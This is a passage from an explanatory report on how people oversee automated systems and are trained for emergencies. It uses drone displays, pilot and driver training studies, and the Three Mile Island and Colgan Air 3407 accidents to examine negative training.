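An automatic system can also cause an emergency while doing exactly what it was set to do. In simulations for the icing project, Bragg and colleagues found that an autopilot set to hold altitude could stall an aircraft with severe ice, especially at low speed. The autopilot used only the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose, and in some cases could not hold altitude without more engine power. Autopilots can also hide the effects of ice, so the pilot may not realise how badly the aircraft is flying. The project proposed reducing the range of manoeuvres the aircraft allows as ice builds up, and telling the pilot that the limits have changed.

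People may also interrupt a machine that is working correctly. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one occasion when they stepped in during automated flight and one when the aircraft prompted the intervention. One pilot said the functions for holding speed or height could seem to do the opposite of what the pilot had asked, which created an urge to take control. Another did not trust the aircraft during an incident "because I don't know what it's doing".

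Taking control may have been the wrong choice in the County Durham accident, where the drone hit a power line. So when a machine acts, its message should include where it is going and what the operator would lose by interrupting it. For example, "Flying to the field, 62 seconds to spare" is more useful than "Returning home".

### How much to show

All of these improvements add information, and an operator can absorb only so much. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied the problem with five recordings, each about 90 seconds long, of simulated searches by several drones. The drones changed what they were doing when, for example, they detected mist or a person, and the screen explained why. The researchers showed one recording to each of 78 people with no drone expertise, and all five to seven people with drone experience.

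When two events happened at once, 64% of the non-experts understood both with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. An advantage for short explanations is plausible, since the most common complaint was that things happened too fast. But the two figures come from different recordings and different groups of people, and with 78 people spread over five recordings, the gap amounts to only a few viewers. The study also measured what people understood, not whether they would have chosen the right response.

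In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts accepted that it was a person, although they could have checked the drone's video. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment cannot show this because every viewer received some explanation. It does show that experienced people can accept a confident error without checking the evidence available to them.

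The researchers recommend giving more detail when the drone is unsure or the consequences are serious, and less for routine events. They also suggest limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because viewers correctly reported about four details on average. The limit may differ for other displays, but it is a useful check on a list of options. For example, a list of three landing places with a distance, a time and a condition for each contains nine details.

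The pilots interviewed by Grindley and colleagues complained mainly about what was missing from their displays, including sounds, trends and safe limits. Some had to remember the normal range for a reading to know whether it was a problem. Data could also be out of date without looking any different. In three of the nine cases where the pilot stepped in first, the aircraft had a fault it had not yet reported. The interviews record a small group's memories of incidents that ended well, so they can't show how often such gaps lead to accidents.

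The complaints are compatible, because the viewers of the drone recordings were overloaded with explanations of what the drones had just done, while the pilots wanted to know what was about to happen. A designer could therefore replace the explanations with trends and limits. Grindley and colleagues point out that people find it hard to spot a trend in numbers and text. A drone display could instead draw the battery charge as a falling line and mark the level at which each landing place goes out of reach. An operator could then see which landing place would go out of reach next, and roughly how soon, without arithmetic.

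## Training people to choose as well as to react

A display can show which landing places are still within reach, but the operator has to pick one, often while busy with something else. Organisations usually prepare people for this by drilling them in a set response to a set emergency. Drills work well as long as the real emergency looks like the practised one.

In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They first presented emergencies as pilots practise them in training, and all 18 pilots responded correctly every time, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways that differed from training, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

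Pilots took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less well when a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, or an engine failure on take-off came as a surprise, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

These pilots knew the right responses, because they had just given them. Their trouble may have begun earlier, at the understanding step. Geven thinks ordinary drills leave out practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder in themselves, which would make the drills look worse than they are.

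Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, look for an explanation in how people form categories. Someone who has only seen sparrows might not recognise a penguin as a bird, and a pilot who has met only textbook engine failures may likewise not recognise an unusual one.

More procedures will not completely solve this problem. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for "if-then" checklists to cover them all. A single drone alert with four or five options is much more manageable, but the operator still has to recognise which case applies.

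### Practice that varies

In *variable practice*, the problem, its timing and its right answer change from one run to the next. Its purpose is *transfer*, which means applying what one learned in training to a situation one did not practise.

Researchers in the Netherlands tried this kind of training with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Each pilot practised for about 30 minutes and made 14 short runs. Six were take-offs with an engine failure. The other eight were low passes over a runway, four with an engine failure and four with a fault in the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right.

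Ten of the pilots had predictable practice. The researchers told them which failure was coming and how to respond, and had them practice each failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten had varied practice. They knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers explained the failure and the response after the first attempt. The researchers also mixed the three types of failure across this group's runs and changed the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed.

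All 20 pilots then took off from a different airport and were told to fly a circuit and land. During take-off the right engine slowly lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. An aircraft with uneven thrust tends to turn and roll towards the weaker engine. Below about 80 knots the control surfaces can't fully counter this, so a pilot who slows down and then adds power on the good engine can lose control. The pilots could avoid this by landing fast, or by using little power and descending steeply. They had practised controlling the aircraft with uneven thrust, but not landing it in that condition.

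| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage with helpful differences in throttle | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |
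| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 s | 24.1 s |

The varied group had looked worse during practice because its pilots generally took longer to identify the failures, as expected when nobody had told them the answer. But they had to work out each time what was wrong and which response fitted, whereas the predictable group could follow the instructions without asking why they worked. In the test, three pilots from the predictable group added power as they were losing control of the roll, which made the problem worse.

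The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to name the failures, although some pilots named neither fault and the rudder comparison included only 12 people. The clear differences were in how the pilots used the throttles. This suggests that varied practice helped them choose a response more than it helped them notice the problem. It may also have helped them understand the problem, since the varied group rated the failures as easier to understand.

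Varied practice did not make the pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the airspeed reading drifted away from the true speed after take-off, a fault that neither group had practised. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group 136, but the difference was not significant. A drone operator who has practised low-battery alerts in changing winds may therefore be no better prepared for a failed camera.

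The exact 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to over 99% for nine successes out of ten, and about 3% to 56% for two out of ten. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005 on Fisher's exact test), but its size is very uncertain, so an organisation that copied the method could not count on 90% of its operators getting the answer right.

The test also followed soon after the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted a week. The researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. Three pilots in the varied group had already lost control of the roll during practice and may have learned from it, though the difference in landings remained significant without them. The varied practice combined three features, being unannounced, mixed and changeable, so it is unclear which mattered most.

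### Faster reactions are not always better choices

Much of the recent research on training for take-over requests concerns cars. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026), formal instruction improves people's understanding of partly automated cars, but most drivers neither look for it nor receive it.

Researchers usually measure how quickly and how well a driver takes over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) divides the quality of the takeover into the driver's own rating and the recorded driving. Reaction times depend heavily on the set-up. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* summarises an analysis of 520 cases in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

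A driver can react quickly and smoothly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, cite a 2019 experiment in which drivers who steered reacted more slowly than those who braked. A course that taught everyone to brake could therefore shorten the average reaction time, even on a road where changing lanes would have been safer. Karimi and colleagues found in their own simulator study that taking over with the pedals was generally faster and safer than with the steering wheel or a button. Braking is often a good choice, but it is a worse one when a lorry is close behind.

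*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of training that speeds people up. The researchers divided 48 novice drivers into three groups of 16. The first learned only the basics of using the system. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then rehearsed taking over from the system four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each attempt.

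Each driver then did mental tasks on a screen while a simulated car drove itself. Four times, a voice told them to take over within six or ten seconds because of roadworks or fog. Drivers who had only the lessons switched off the automation 0.85 seconds sooner than the basic group, and those who had also practised did so 0.82 seconds sooner, so adding practice did not make the reaction any faster. Practice may have improved the driving afterwards. The practice group stayed about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the basic group (p = 0.023), but its lane position did not differ significantly from that of the group that had only the lessons.

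Some of these gains may have come from paying more attention to the road before the request, which is useful but different from being better at taking over. During that period, drivers in the practice group spent about 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the basic group did, and they completed fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues taught the practice group to choose a suitable manoeuvre after taking control, but their measures do not show whether the drivers chose well.

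### More knowledge without better decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) scored drivers' decisions in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*. In two experiments with 60 drivers each, they taught the drivers about cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, lane-keeping assistance, and a system that combines speed and steering control. In a simulator, the drivers then faced conditions that make these systems unreliable, such as fog or a sharp curve, and had to decide whether to switch them off.

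The first experiment compared a basic course with two longer versions, one that added lessons on distraction and overtrust and one that added questions with feedback. Feedback produced the largest gain in knowledge. Scores on cruise control, for example, rose from 62% to 91% with feedback and from 70% to 82% with the basic course. But drivers in all three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time, and their reaction times did not differ significantly either.

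In the second experiment, half the drivers learned from a video and half in a real car on a test track. Within each half, some watched a demonstration and the others practised, either by answering questions about what to do in the video group or by driving in the car group. Each group had 15 people and nine situations, so the correct decisions can be added up.

| Training | Correct decisions | Share |
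|---|---|---|
| Video demonstration | 96 of 135 | 71% |
| Video practice | 94 of 135 | 70% |
| Demonstration in a car | 90 of 135 | 67% |
| Practice in a car | 92 of 135 | 68% |

The kind of training made no significant difference to decisions, but it did affect some reaction times. With cruise control, drivers who had practised in a car took about ten seconds to respond when they decided correctly, while those who had watched a demonstration in a car took just under six. A comparison based only on speed would have favoured the demonstration, although it did not lead to better decisions.

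The researchers suggest that training in a car may help most in situations like those on the track, such as using cruise control on a sharp curve. Their table does not support that example, since 18 of the 30 drivers trained in a car decided correctly there, compared with 19 of the 30 trained with a video. The results for a different curve, with the combined system switched on, fit the idea better, since 29 of the 30 drivers trained in a car decided correctly, compared with 23 of the 30 trained with a video. But with nine situations compared, one such gap could easily be chance.

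Training may still improve decisions. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so all four methods might have helped equally. The cars also gave no take-over request, so some wrong decisions were probably failures to notice a faded lane line or an approaching tunnel. In the first experiment, the systems kept working perfectly in the supposedly unreliable situations. A few participants said afterwards that they had left the systems on because nothing was going wrong, which is a defensible choice.

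Drivers could also make the right decision too late. In the second experiment, 54 of the 60 drivers decided correctly in heavy traffic, but there were eight collisions. If nobody crashed twice, at least two of the drivers who crashed had decided correctly. Trainers should therefore record separately whether the choice was correct and how long it took.

Teaching people what to look for may also help. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles through Hazard Perception* (2024) describes a simulator study in which novices took over control better in hazardous traffic if they had practised spotting hazards in addition to learning the system's limits. Drone operators could similarly practise finding wires, people and soft ground through the camera.

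### What to use each method for

Briefings are easy to give and everyone needs one, but they prepare people poorly for a surprise. Many participants in the drone experiment broke a landing rule they had just read. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots who met a surprise stall strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

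| Method | What it seems good for | Evidence on choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Teaching rules; sometimes faster reactions | People often fail to apply the rules |
| Demonstration | Showing the controls and the system's limits | No significant difference from practice among drivers |
| Practice with set cases | Carrying out a known response | Reliable in the familiar form, much less so in others |
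| Variable practice | Matching the response to the situation | Large benefit in one small experiment |

The methods in the table can't be ranked fairly, because the evidence comes from different people doing different jobs. Still, it makes sense to brief people first, show them the controls, and then spend most of the simulator time on varied cases. Beginners may need some repetition before those cases, because someone who can't yet fly the drone or find the landing button will learn little from a surprise.

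Another approach is to teach one routine for any emergency. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study with 40 two-pilot crews, some of whom had a briefing and an hour of practice in such a routine. These pilots learned to put the nose on the horizon, set 80% power and level the wings before analysing the problem and choosing what to do. The RAC Foundation's *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* introduces a similar routine for drivers, called CHAT, for "CHeck, Assess and Takeover".

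A routine like this can stop people from acting on their first idea. But it has to suit the machine, since a drone that hovers while its operator thinks uses up its battery. The routine also doesn't show the operator which landing places are within reach.

### How long the training lasts

None of these training experiments shows how long the benefit lasts, because the researchers tested people soon after training them. This is a serious gap for rare alerts, since an operator may finish a course in March and not get the first real low-battery alert until November.

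Long gaps in practice are normal in aviation too. The US aviation regulator warns that many pilots review and practise emergencies only during flight reviews or other recurrent training (FAA, 2022). In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) mention a 1971 study that regulators used as guidance when setting minimum experience. But a rule about flying hours is a poor guide to how long someone will remember that the wind changes the right response to an alert, because an operator can fly every week without ever having to make that decision.

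An organisation can measure how quickly operators lose the ability to choose the right response by giving them a few unannounced cases at different intervals after training. In an invented example, operators choose correctly in 90% of cases on the day of training, 85% after one month and 70% after three. If the organisation wants at least 80%, and accuracy falls steadily between one and three months, operators would reach that limit at about seven weeks, so it could schedule a refresher every six. It should test different people at each interval, because practice from one test would improve results on the next.

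The same approach can show what a refresher needs to contain. Half the operators could reread the rules while the others worked through four new cases, and both groups could then take the same test. If rereading worked just as well, the organisation could save simulator time.

The FAA also recommends *chair flying*, which means sitting down and mentally rehearsing a flight and its emergencies. A drone operator could do this before each job by picking a point on the route, imagining the alert there, and deciding where to land in that day's wind. This takes a couple of minutes and gives the operator both practice and a plan for the flight. It seems a sensible addition to simulator refreshers, but an operator who has misunderstood the rules will rehearse the mistake.

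### A session plan for one alert

The following plan is for the low-battery alert in the earlier worked example. It takes about 90 minutes and needs a simulator, a trainer and one trainee. It is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

In the 10-minute option rules exercise, the drone is 1,500 metres from home and 1,200 metres from a field in the opposite direction. The trainee gets a card listing the lowest battery charge at which each landing place is still an option. Each figure includes enough charge for the landing, the 10% reserve, and 30 spare seconds for turning and gusts.

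| Landing place | Wind blowing from home to field | No wind | Wind blowing from field to home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| Field | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Directly below | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The spare seconds raise the figure for flying home against the wind from 28% to 30%. The trainee does not have to calculate these figures, but should be able to explain why the figure for flying home is higher in a headwind. The card also gives the conditions for the ground.

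**Contrasting cases (20 minutes).** Every case has the same alert, with the charge at 22% and the drone in the same place. Only the wind and the ground change.

| Case | Wind | Ground | Right response | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home to field | Field clear, trees below | Fly to the field | Home needs 30% |
| B | Field to home | Field clear, trees below | Fly home | The field needs 27% |
| C | Home to field | People on the field, clear ground below | Land directly below | Home is out of reach and the field is occupied |
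| D | None | Field clear, trees below | Fly to the field | Home needs 24% |

The trainer presents A and B together, then A and C, so that the trainee sees which fact changed the answer. At first the trainee takes as long as needed and explains each choice aloud. Later the trainer cuts the time to ten seconds.

Training should also include a case in which every option breaks a rule, such as one with people on the field, trees below and a headwind towards home. The drone might get home by using most of its reserve, or the operator could bring it down in the trees and probably lose it. The organisation needs to decide beforehand what operators should sacrifice first, because trainers who make up their own answers on the day may contradict each other.

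**Unannounced cases (60 minutes, including feedback).** The trainee now inspects a simulated roof or searches for a missing person, and does not know what will happen. There are 14 runs of about two minutes, in random order:

- Three in which the right answer is the field, three in which it is home, and three in which it is directly below.
- Two in which the charge drops ten percentage points within a minute, before any alert. The trainee should stop trusting the reading and land at the nearest usable place.
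- One with a different alert, such as a failed camera.
- Two in which nothing goes wrong.

With this mix, a trainee who always flies to the field will usually be wrong. The quiet runs matter too, because someone who expects an emergency every two minutes isn't really facing an unannounced one.

The trainer can also vary the surprise. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes surprise, which the researchers produced with rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events, from startle, which they produced with sudden, loud or threatening ones. Puzzling events are more useful for practice in choosing, because a louder alarm may startle the trainee but does not change where the drone can land.

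After each run, before revealing the result, the trainer asks which options the trainee considered and why they rejected the others. A trainee who flies to the field in case A "because it's nearer" has chosen correctly but for the wrong reason. The field is also nearer in case B, where the drone can't reach it without using the reserve. If the trainer says only "correct", the trainee will be more confident in a rule that fails when the wind reverses.

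The trainer then shows the spare time for each option and separately records the choice, the reason and the time to the first action. Trainees should get no extra credit for speed while the chosen option is still open. In case A, the operator can wait 32 seconds and still have the 30 spare seconds, so spending five seconds checking the wind is better than leaving for home at once. When a trainee gives a wrong reason, the trainer goes back to the two cases that show why it is wrong, then returns to the same point later in an unannounced run with different details.

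## When training teaches the wrong response

A trainee who picks the right landing place for the wrong reason, and hears only "correct", may leave the session worse prepared than before. This is *negative training*, training that makes the wrong response more likely in real operation. The US aviation regulator, quoted in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, also defines the harm as unintentional.

Training can teach the wrong response in at least three ways. Trainees may learn a rule that usually works and then apply it where it doesn't, like an operator who flies home at every low-battery alert, even into a strong headwind. An exercise may reward the wrong goal. If the trainer scores only speed, for example, people learn to set off before checking the wind. A drill may also remove the need to recognise the situation. If trainees know that the next alert will be for a low battery, they never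 have to work out what is wrong.

### Three Mile Island

In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island thought their reactor had too much coolant when it was losing it. Instructors had taught them to keep the system from "going solid", which happens when water fills a tank called the pressuriser. This rule usually worked. Water carried heat away from the reactor under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. The pressuriser normally held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, and operators controlled the pressure of the whole system through this cushion of steam. Without the steam, pressure would be hard to control and the equipment might suffer damage.

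The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. The coolant heated and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed.

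| Time after the pumps stopped | In the plant | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve fails to close | Start a pump to add water |
| 48 seconds | Pressure is falling, but the pressuriser level starts to rise | |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons a minute | |
| About 4½ minutes | The level is still rising | Stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
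| About 5½ minutes | Water starts to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushes more water into the pressuriser | Begin draining water from the system |

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, told the commission he had believed "we were soon going to have a solid system".

A simple equation shows why the rule failed. Ignoring the expansion of hot water,

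water in the system = (volume of the reactor and pipes − steam bubbles in them) + water in the pressuriser

As long as there are no bubbles, a rising pressuriser level means there is more water in the system. Once the water boils, the level can rise even as the total amount of water falls. For example, if the pressuriser gained 200 cubic feet of water while bubbles filled 500 cubic feet of the reactor and pipes, the system would have lost 300 cubic feet of water.

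Falling pressure was the clue that the usual case no longer applied, but the operators had never practised with a rising level and falling pressure together. The simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, could not show that combination, and the training there did not cover accidents with several failures at once. George Kunder, a plant superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, had never seen a high level with low pressure either.

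The President's Commission found that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. It held the operators' training partly responsible for turning a minor event into a serious accident. It also blamed confusing procedures, a badly designed control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. Because of these other causes, no one can say how much difference better training alone would have made.

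Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedure for a loss of coolant. But for more than two hours the operators did not realise they were losing coolant. Cutting the flow would have been reasonable if the system had been too full. The rule had taught them what a high level meant as well as what to do about it, so the training led them to misunderstand the problem before they chose a response.

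The operators followed their training again just after 5 a.m., when the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. To protect the equipment, the operators shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. This stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

The exam results of operators at Three Mile Island had not shown a problem with their training. Candidates from the plant scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations and operating tests, and the plant's training met the NRC's standard.

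The NRC first reacted to the accident by issuing new rules that were just as rigid. It told operators never to override automatic safety systems, but soon changed this instruction. In April it required plants of this design to keep at least two main coolant pumps running once the emergency pumps came on, and in July it told them to shut the main pumps down. An operator who had drilled the April rule until it was automatic would have had to unlearn it by August. The NRC's *Initial Simulator Improvement* sets out aims for later training that seem sounder, including realistic practice with combinations of failures and errors, and better diagnosis.

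### Stall exercises that rewarded holding height

Pilots usually lose some height when they lower the nose to recover from a stall, but for many years airlines trained them to recover without losing any. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and investigator for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the exercise in *The Crosscheck*. Simulators could not reproduce a full stall, so pilots practised only up to the stall warning. To pass, they had to add power and adjust the nose carefully enough to stay at the same height. The exercise became so predictable that every airline pilot could do it well.

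Speakers at a 2010 conference criticised how pilots were taught to recover from stalls, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010). Dave Carbaugh, a Boeing chief pilot, said that instructors often ran the exercise from a script, as a precision manoeuvre to prepare for a test. "Powering out", or using full thrust while trying to hold height, can dangerously prolong a stall. Saving height is a sensible aim close to the ground, but most of the real accidents and incidents began with enough height to recover.

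The script also didn't teach pilots to recognise an unexpected stall, which is the hard part. Pilots typically practised between 5,000 and 10,000 feet above the ground, whereas recent accidents had happened at high altitude or on the approach to landing. David McKenney, an airline captain who had helped lead a working group on stalls, said that most pilots who experienced a real stall had the autopilot on, and that very few had ever trained that way.

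An Airborne Express DC-8 crashed near Narrows, Virginia, in December 1996, killing all six people on board. The crew had stalled the aircraft on purpose during a test flight, and both pilots left the nose high as it fell. Because they had planned the stall, surprise is a less likely explanation than in most stall accidents. Cox writes that a senior manager had insisted on recovering the company's DC-8s from stalls with power rather than by lowering the nose, and that the simulator was too crude to expose the mistake. Cox knew the captain and had been sure that he understood how to recover. His account is partly personal, but if it is right, training and pressure from a manager led an experienced pilot to act against what he already knew.

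### Colgan Air 3407

Investigators did not conclude that the old stall exercises caused the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, though people often blame them for it. On the night of 12 February 2009, the aircraft, a twin-propeller Bombardier Q400, was approaching Buffalo, New York, in icing conditions. As a precaution against ice, the captain had set a switch that made the stall warning come on at a speed about 15 knots higher than normal. But the crew were using a landing speed of 118 knots, the speed for an aircraft without ice, instead of 138 knots. For 18 seconds, a marker on the speed display showed the aircraft slowing towards the warning speed, and neither pilot reacted.

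The stick shaker came on at 131 knots. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), the aircraft was not close to stalling. The early setting gave the pilots a margin of 20 to 22 knots, compared with the usual 5 to 7. The captain added power but also pulled the control column back with a force of 37 pounds, which raised the load on the wings to about 1.4 times normal. The speed at which a wing stalls rises with the square root of the load. A wing that would have stalled at about 110 knots in steady flight would now stall at

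110 × √1.4 ≈ 130 knots

The aircraft had slowed to 125 knots, so the captain's pull caused the stall that the alert was meant to prevent. A *stick pusher*, which automatically moves the control column forward to lower the nose, then activated three times. The captain pulled against it with 41, 90 and then 160 pounds of force. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010) concludes that the captain's response should have been automatic, but that his actions were inconsistent with his training and consistent with "startle and confusion". Cox partly disagrees, because he thinks the captain's pull was consistent with the goal of level flight he had learned. The size of the pull counts against this explanation, because a load factor of 1.4 curves the flight path upwards, and the nose rose to about 18 degrees. But a startled pilot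 trying to hold his height might still have pulled too hard, so the recorded forces don't rule out Cox's explanation.

The NTSB found that the standard exercises had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall, and that pilots needed training on what a stick pusher does. These gaps don't show that the training taught the captain to pull.

The only material that the NTSB called negative training was a NASA video about icing that Colgan showed its pilots. It might have led them to think that the Q400's tailplane could stall, although there was no evidence that it could. The NTSB considered it unlikely that the captain was deliberately attempting to recover from a tailplane stall, which requires roughly the opposite response to a wing stall. Training can therefore be misleading without having caused a particular accident, and an organisation can remove it without settling whether it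 did.

### The new exercises and the accident record

The new training had a different goal. Airbus, ATR, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer agreed on a common procedure in which the pilot disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, lowers the nose until the aircraft is out of the stall, and levels the wings. The pilot adjusts thrust "as needed" only after these steps. Claude Lelaie, a retired Airbus test pilot, told the 2010 conference that an aircraft at high altitude may already be close to full thrust, and that reducing thrust sometimes helps because engines below the wings tend to push the nose up.

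McKenney's group also wanted instructors to surprise crews with stalls during other exercises, including at 1,000 to 3,000 feet on the approach to landing. The US aviation regulator issued new guidance in 2012 and new training rules in 2013.

Cox believes the changes worked for US airlines. He counts stall accidents involving four large jets and 16 turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008. He writes that no airline pilot has had an accident from mishandling a stall since 2009. Two regional crews pulled back in stalls in 2012 and 2013, before they had received the new training, but both recovered.

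The record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about training. The accidents stopped in 2009, several years before the rules changed. Fewer crews may also have let their aircraft get slow enough to stall, since the NTSB had called for better airspeed monitoring as well as better stall exercises. Accident counts don't show whether crews avoided stalls or responded to them better, and the wrong response was the more common problem in the stalls that the NASA researchers classified. Even briefed pilots often depart from the recovery procedure in a surprise stall, so teaching the right procedure is not enough.

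### Practising past the alarm

To practise recovering from a full stall in the new exercises, pilots have to ignore the alarms that come before it, although in real flight they should respond to the first one. Some training experts feared this would teach pilots to respond late. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, tested this with 40 pilots from one airline.

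Each pilot practised 12 recoveries in a moving simulator. Each recovery began at the low-speed alert, at the stick shaker, or when the stalled aircraft had rolled to 45 degrees. The 20 pilots in the delayed-response group slowed the aircraft themselves and flew past the earlier alarms until they reached the point where they had to recover. The 20 pilots in the immediate-response group began with the simulator paused at that point. They knew which stage of the stall was coming, had time to look at the instruments, and had to recover as soon as the simulation started.

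Afterwards, a strong gust stalled the aircraft without warning just after take-off, while the pilot was looking away to change a setting. In a separate test, the pilots saw six situations with the speed reading covered and had to say whether each was a stall.

| Measure | Delayed response | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Time to lower the nose after the gust | 2.36 s | 2.49 s |
| Lowest load during recovery (1 g is normal) | 0.50 g | 0.39 g |
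| Time pressure felt, out of 100 | 66.3 | 52.8 |
| Median share of situations judged correctly | 100% | 83% |
| Mistook high-speed shaking for a stall | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Flying past the alarms during practice did not slow pilots' reactions by a statistically significant amount, and the standard errors suggest that any delay was at most about 0.2 seconds. This is fairly reassuring, though half an hour of practice may be too little to create a bad habit.

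The delayed-response group felt more time pressure after the gust than in a stall test before training, while the other group did not (p = 0.014 for the difference between these changes). Pilots in the delayed-response group also tended to lower the nose less sharply. Landman and colleagues don't classify this gentler response as good or bad. These pilots may have understood the situation sooner and recovered more smoothly, or they may have hesitated because they had not practised sudden recoveries.

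The recognition test is more relevant to drills that remove the need to recognise a situation. Pilots in the immediate-response group had never watched a stall develop, and four of them mistook the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast for a stall. Lowering the nose to recover from a stall would have made the aircraft fly even faster. Landman and colleagues report p = 0.035 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.11. The overall difference in recognition was not significant either (p = 0.072). The pilots answered only by pressing a button, so the test doesn't show how they would have used the controls.

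Landman and colleagues conclude that both methods had benefits, and they recommend using both surprise handovers and stalls that pilots bring on themselves. They call the study exploratory because they compared many measures without correcting for the number of tests. *Negative transfer of training*, a longer report on the same experiment, adds that the pilots as a whole improved on nearly every measure of stall recovery. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

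### How to detect negative training

Trainers can check whether a drill has taught the wrong response by giving trainees a case that looks like the drill but needs a different response, and seeing who still makes the drilled response. The high-speed shaking in the recognition test is one such case.

| What people learned | Case in which it is wrong | Sign of negative training |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the flow when the pressuriser level is high | The level rises while the pressure falls | The operator cuts the flow |
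| Add power and hold height at a stall warning | A stall at high altitude with thrust near maximum | The pilot keeps the nose up |
| Shaking means a stall | The aircraft is flying too fast | The pilot lowers the nose |
| Fly to the field when the battery is low | The wind is blowing from the field towards home | The operator heads for the field |

A wrong response after training does not show that the training caused it, because some people would have made the same mistake without it. To check, the organisation should give the same case to similar people who have not yet done the drill. If 30% of the untrained group and 60% of the trained group choose the wrong response, the drill is probably doing harm. If both groups get it wrong equally often, the drill has merely failed to help.

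The test should also include ordinary cases where the drilled response is right. Otherwise trainees may learn that the obvious answer is always wrong, which would be another form of negative training.

The results for ordinary and exceptional cases need to stay separate, because an average can hide the damage. In an invented example, a drill raises correct responses in ordinary cases from 60% to 95% but lowers them in exceptional cases from 60% to 20%. If one alert in ten is exceptional, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 87.5%. But suppose that a mistake in an exceptional case costs ten times as much as a mistake in an ordinary one, which costs one unit. The average cost per alert is then

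before the drill: 0.9 × 0.40 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.40 × 10 = 0.76

after the drill: 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.80 × 10 ≈ 0.85

The organisation would have better scores and higher losses.

Nobody could have run this test on the Three Mile Island operators with the supplier's simulator, because it could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. This had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, when a relief valve stuck open. The operators there interfered with the emergency cooling, but there was no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but it did not.

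Incidents like this make good test cases. An organisation can search its own records, and those of others with the same equipment, for occasions when people did what they had learned to do and it was wrong. It can then check whether its simulator can reproduce them.

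## Testing operators before relying on them

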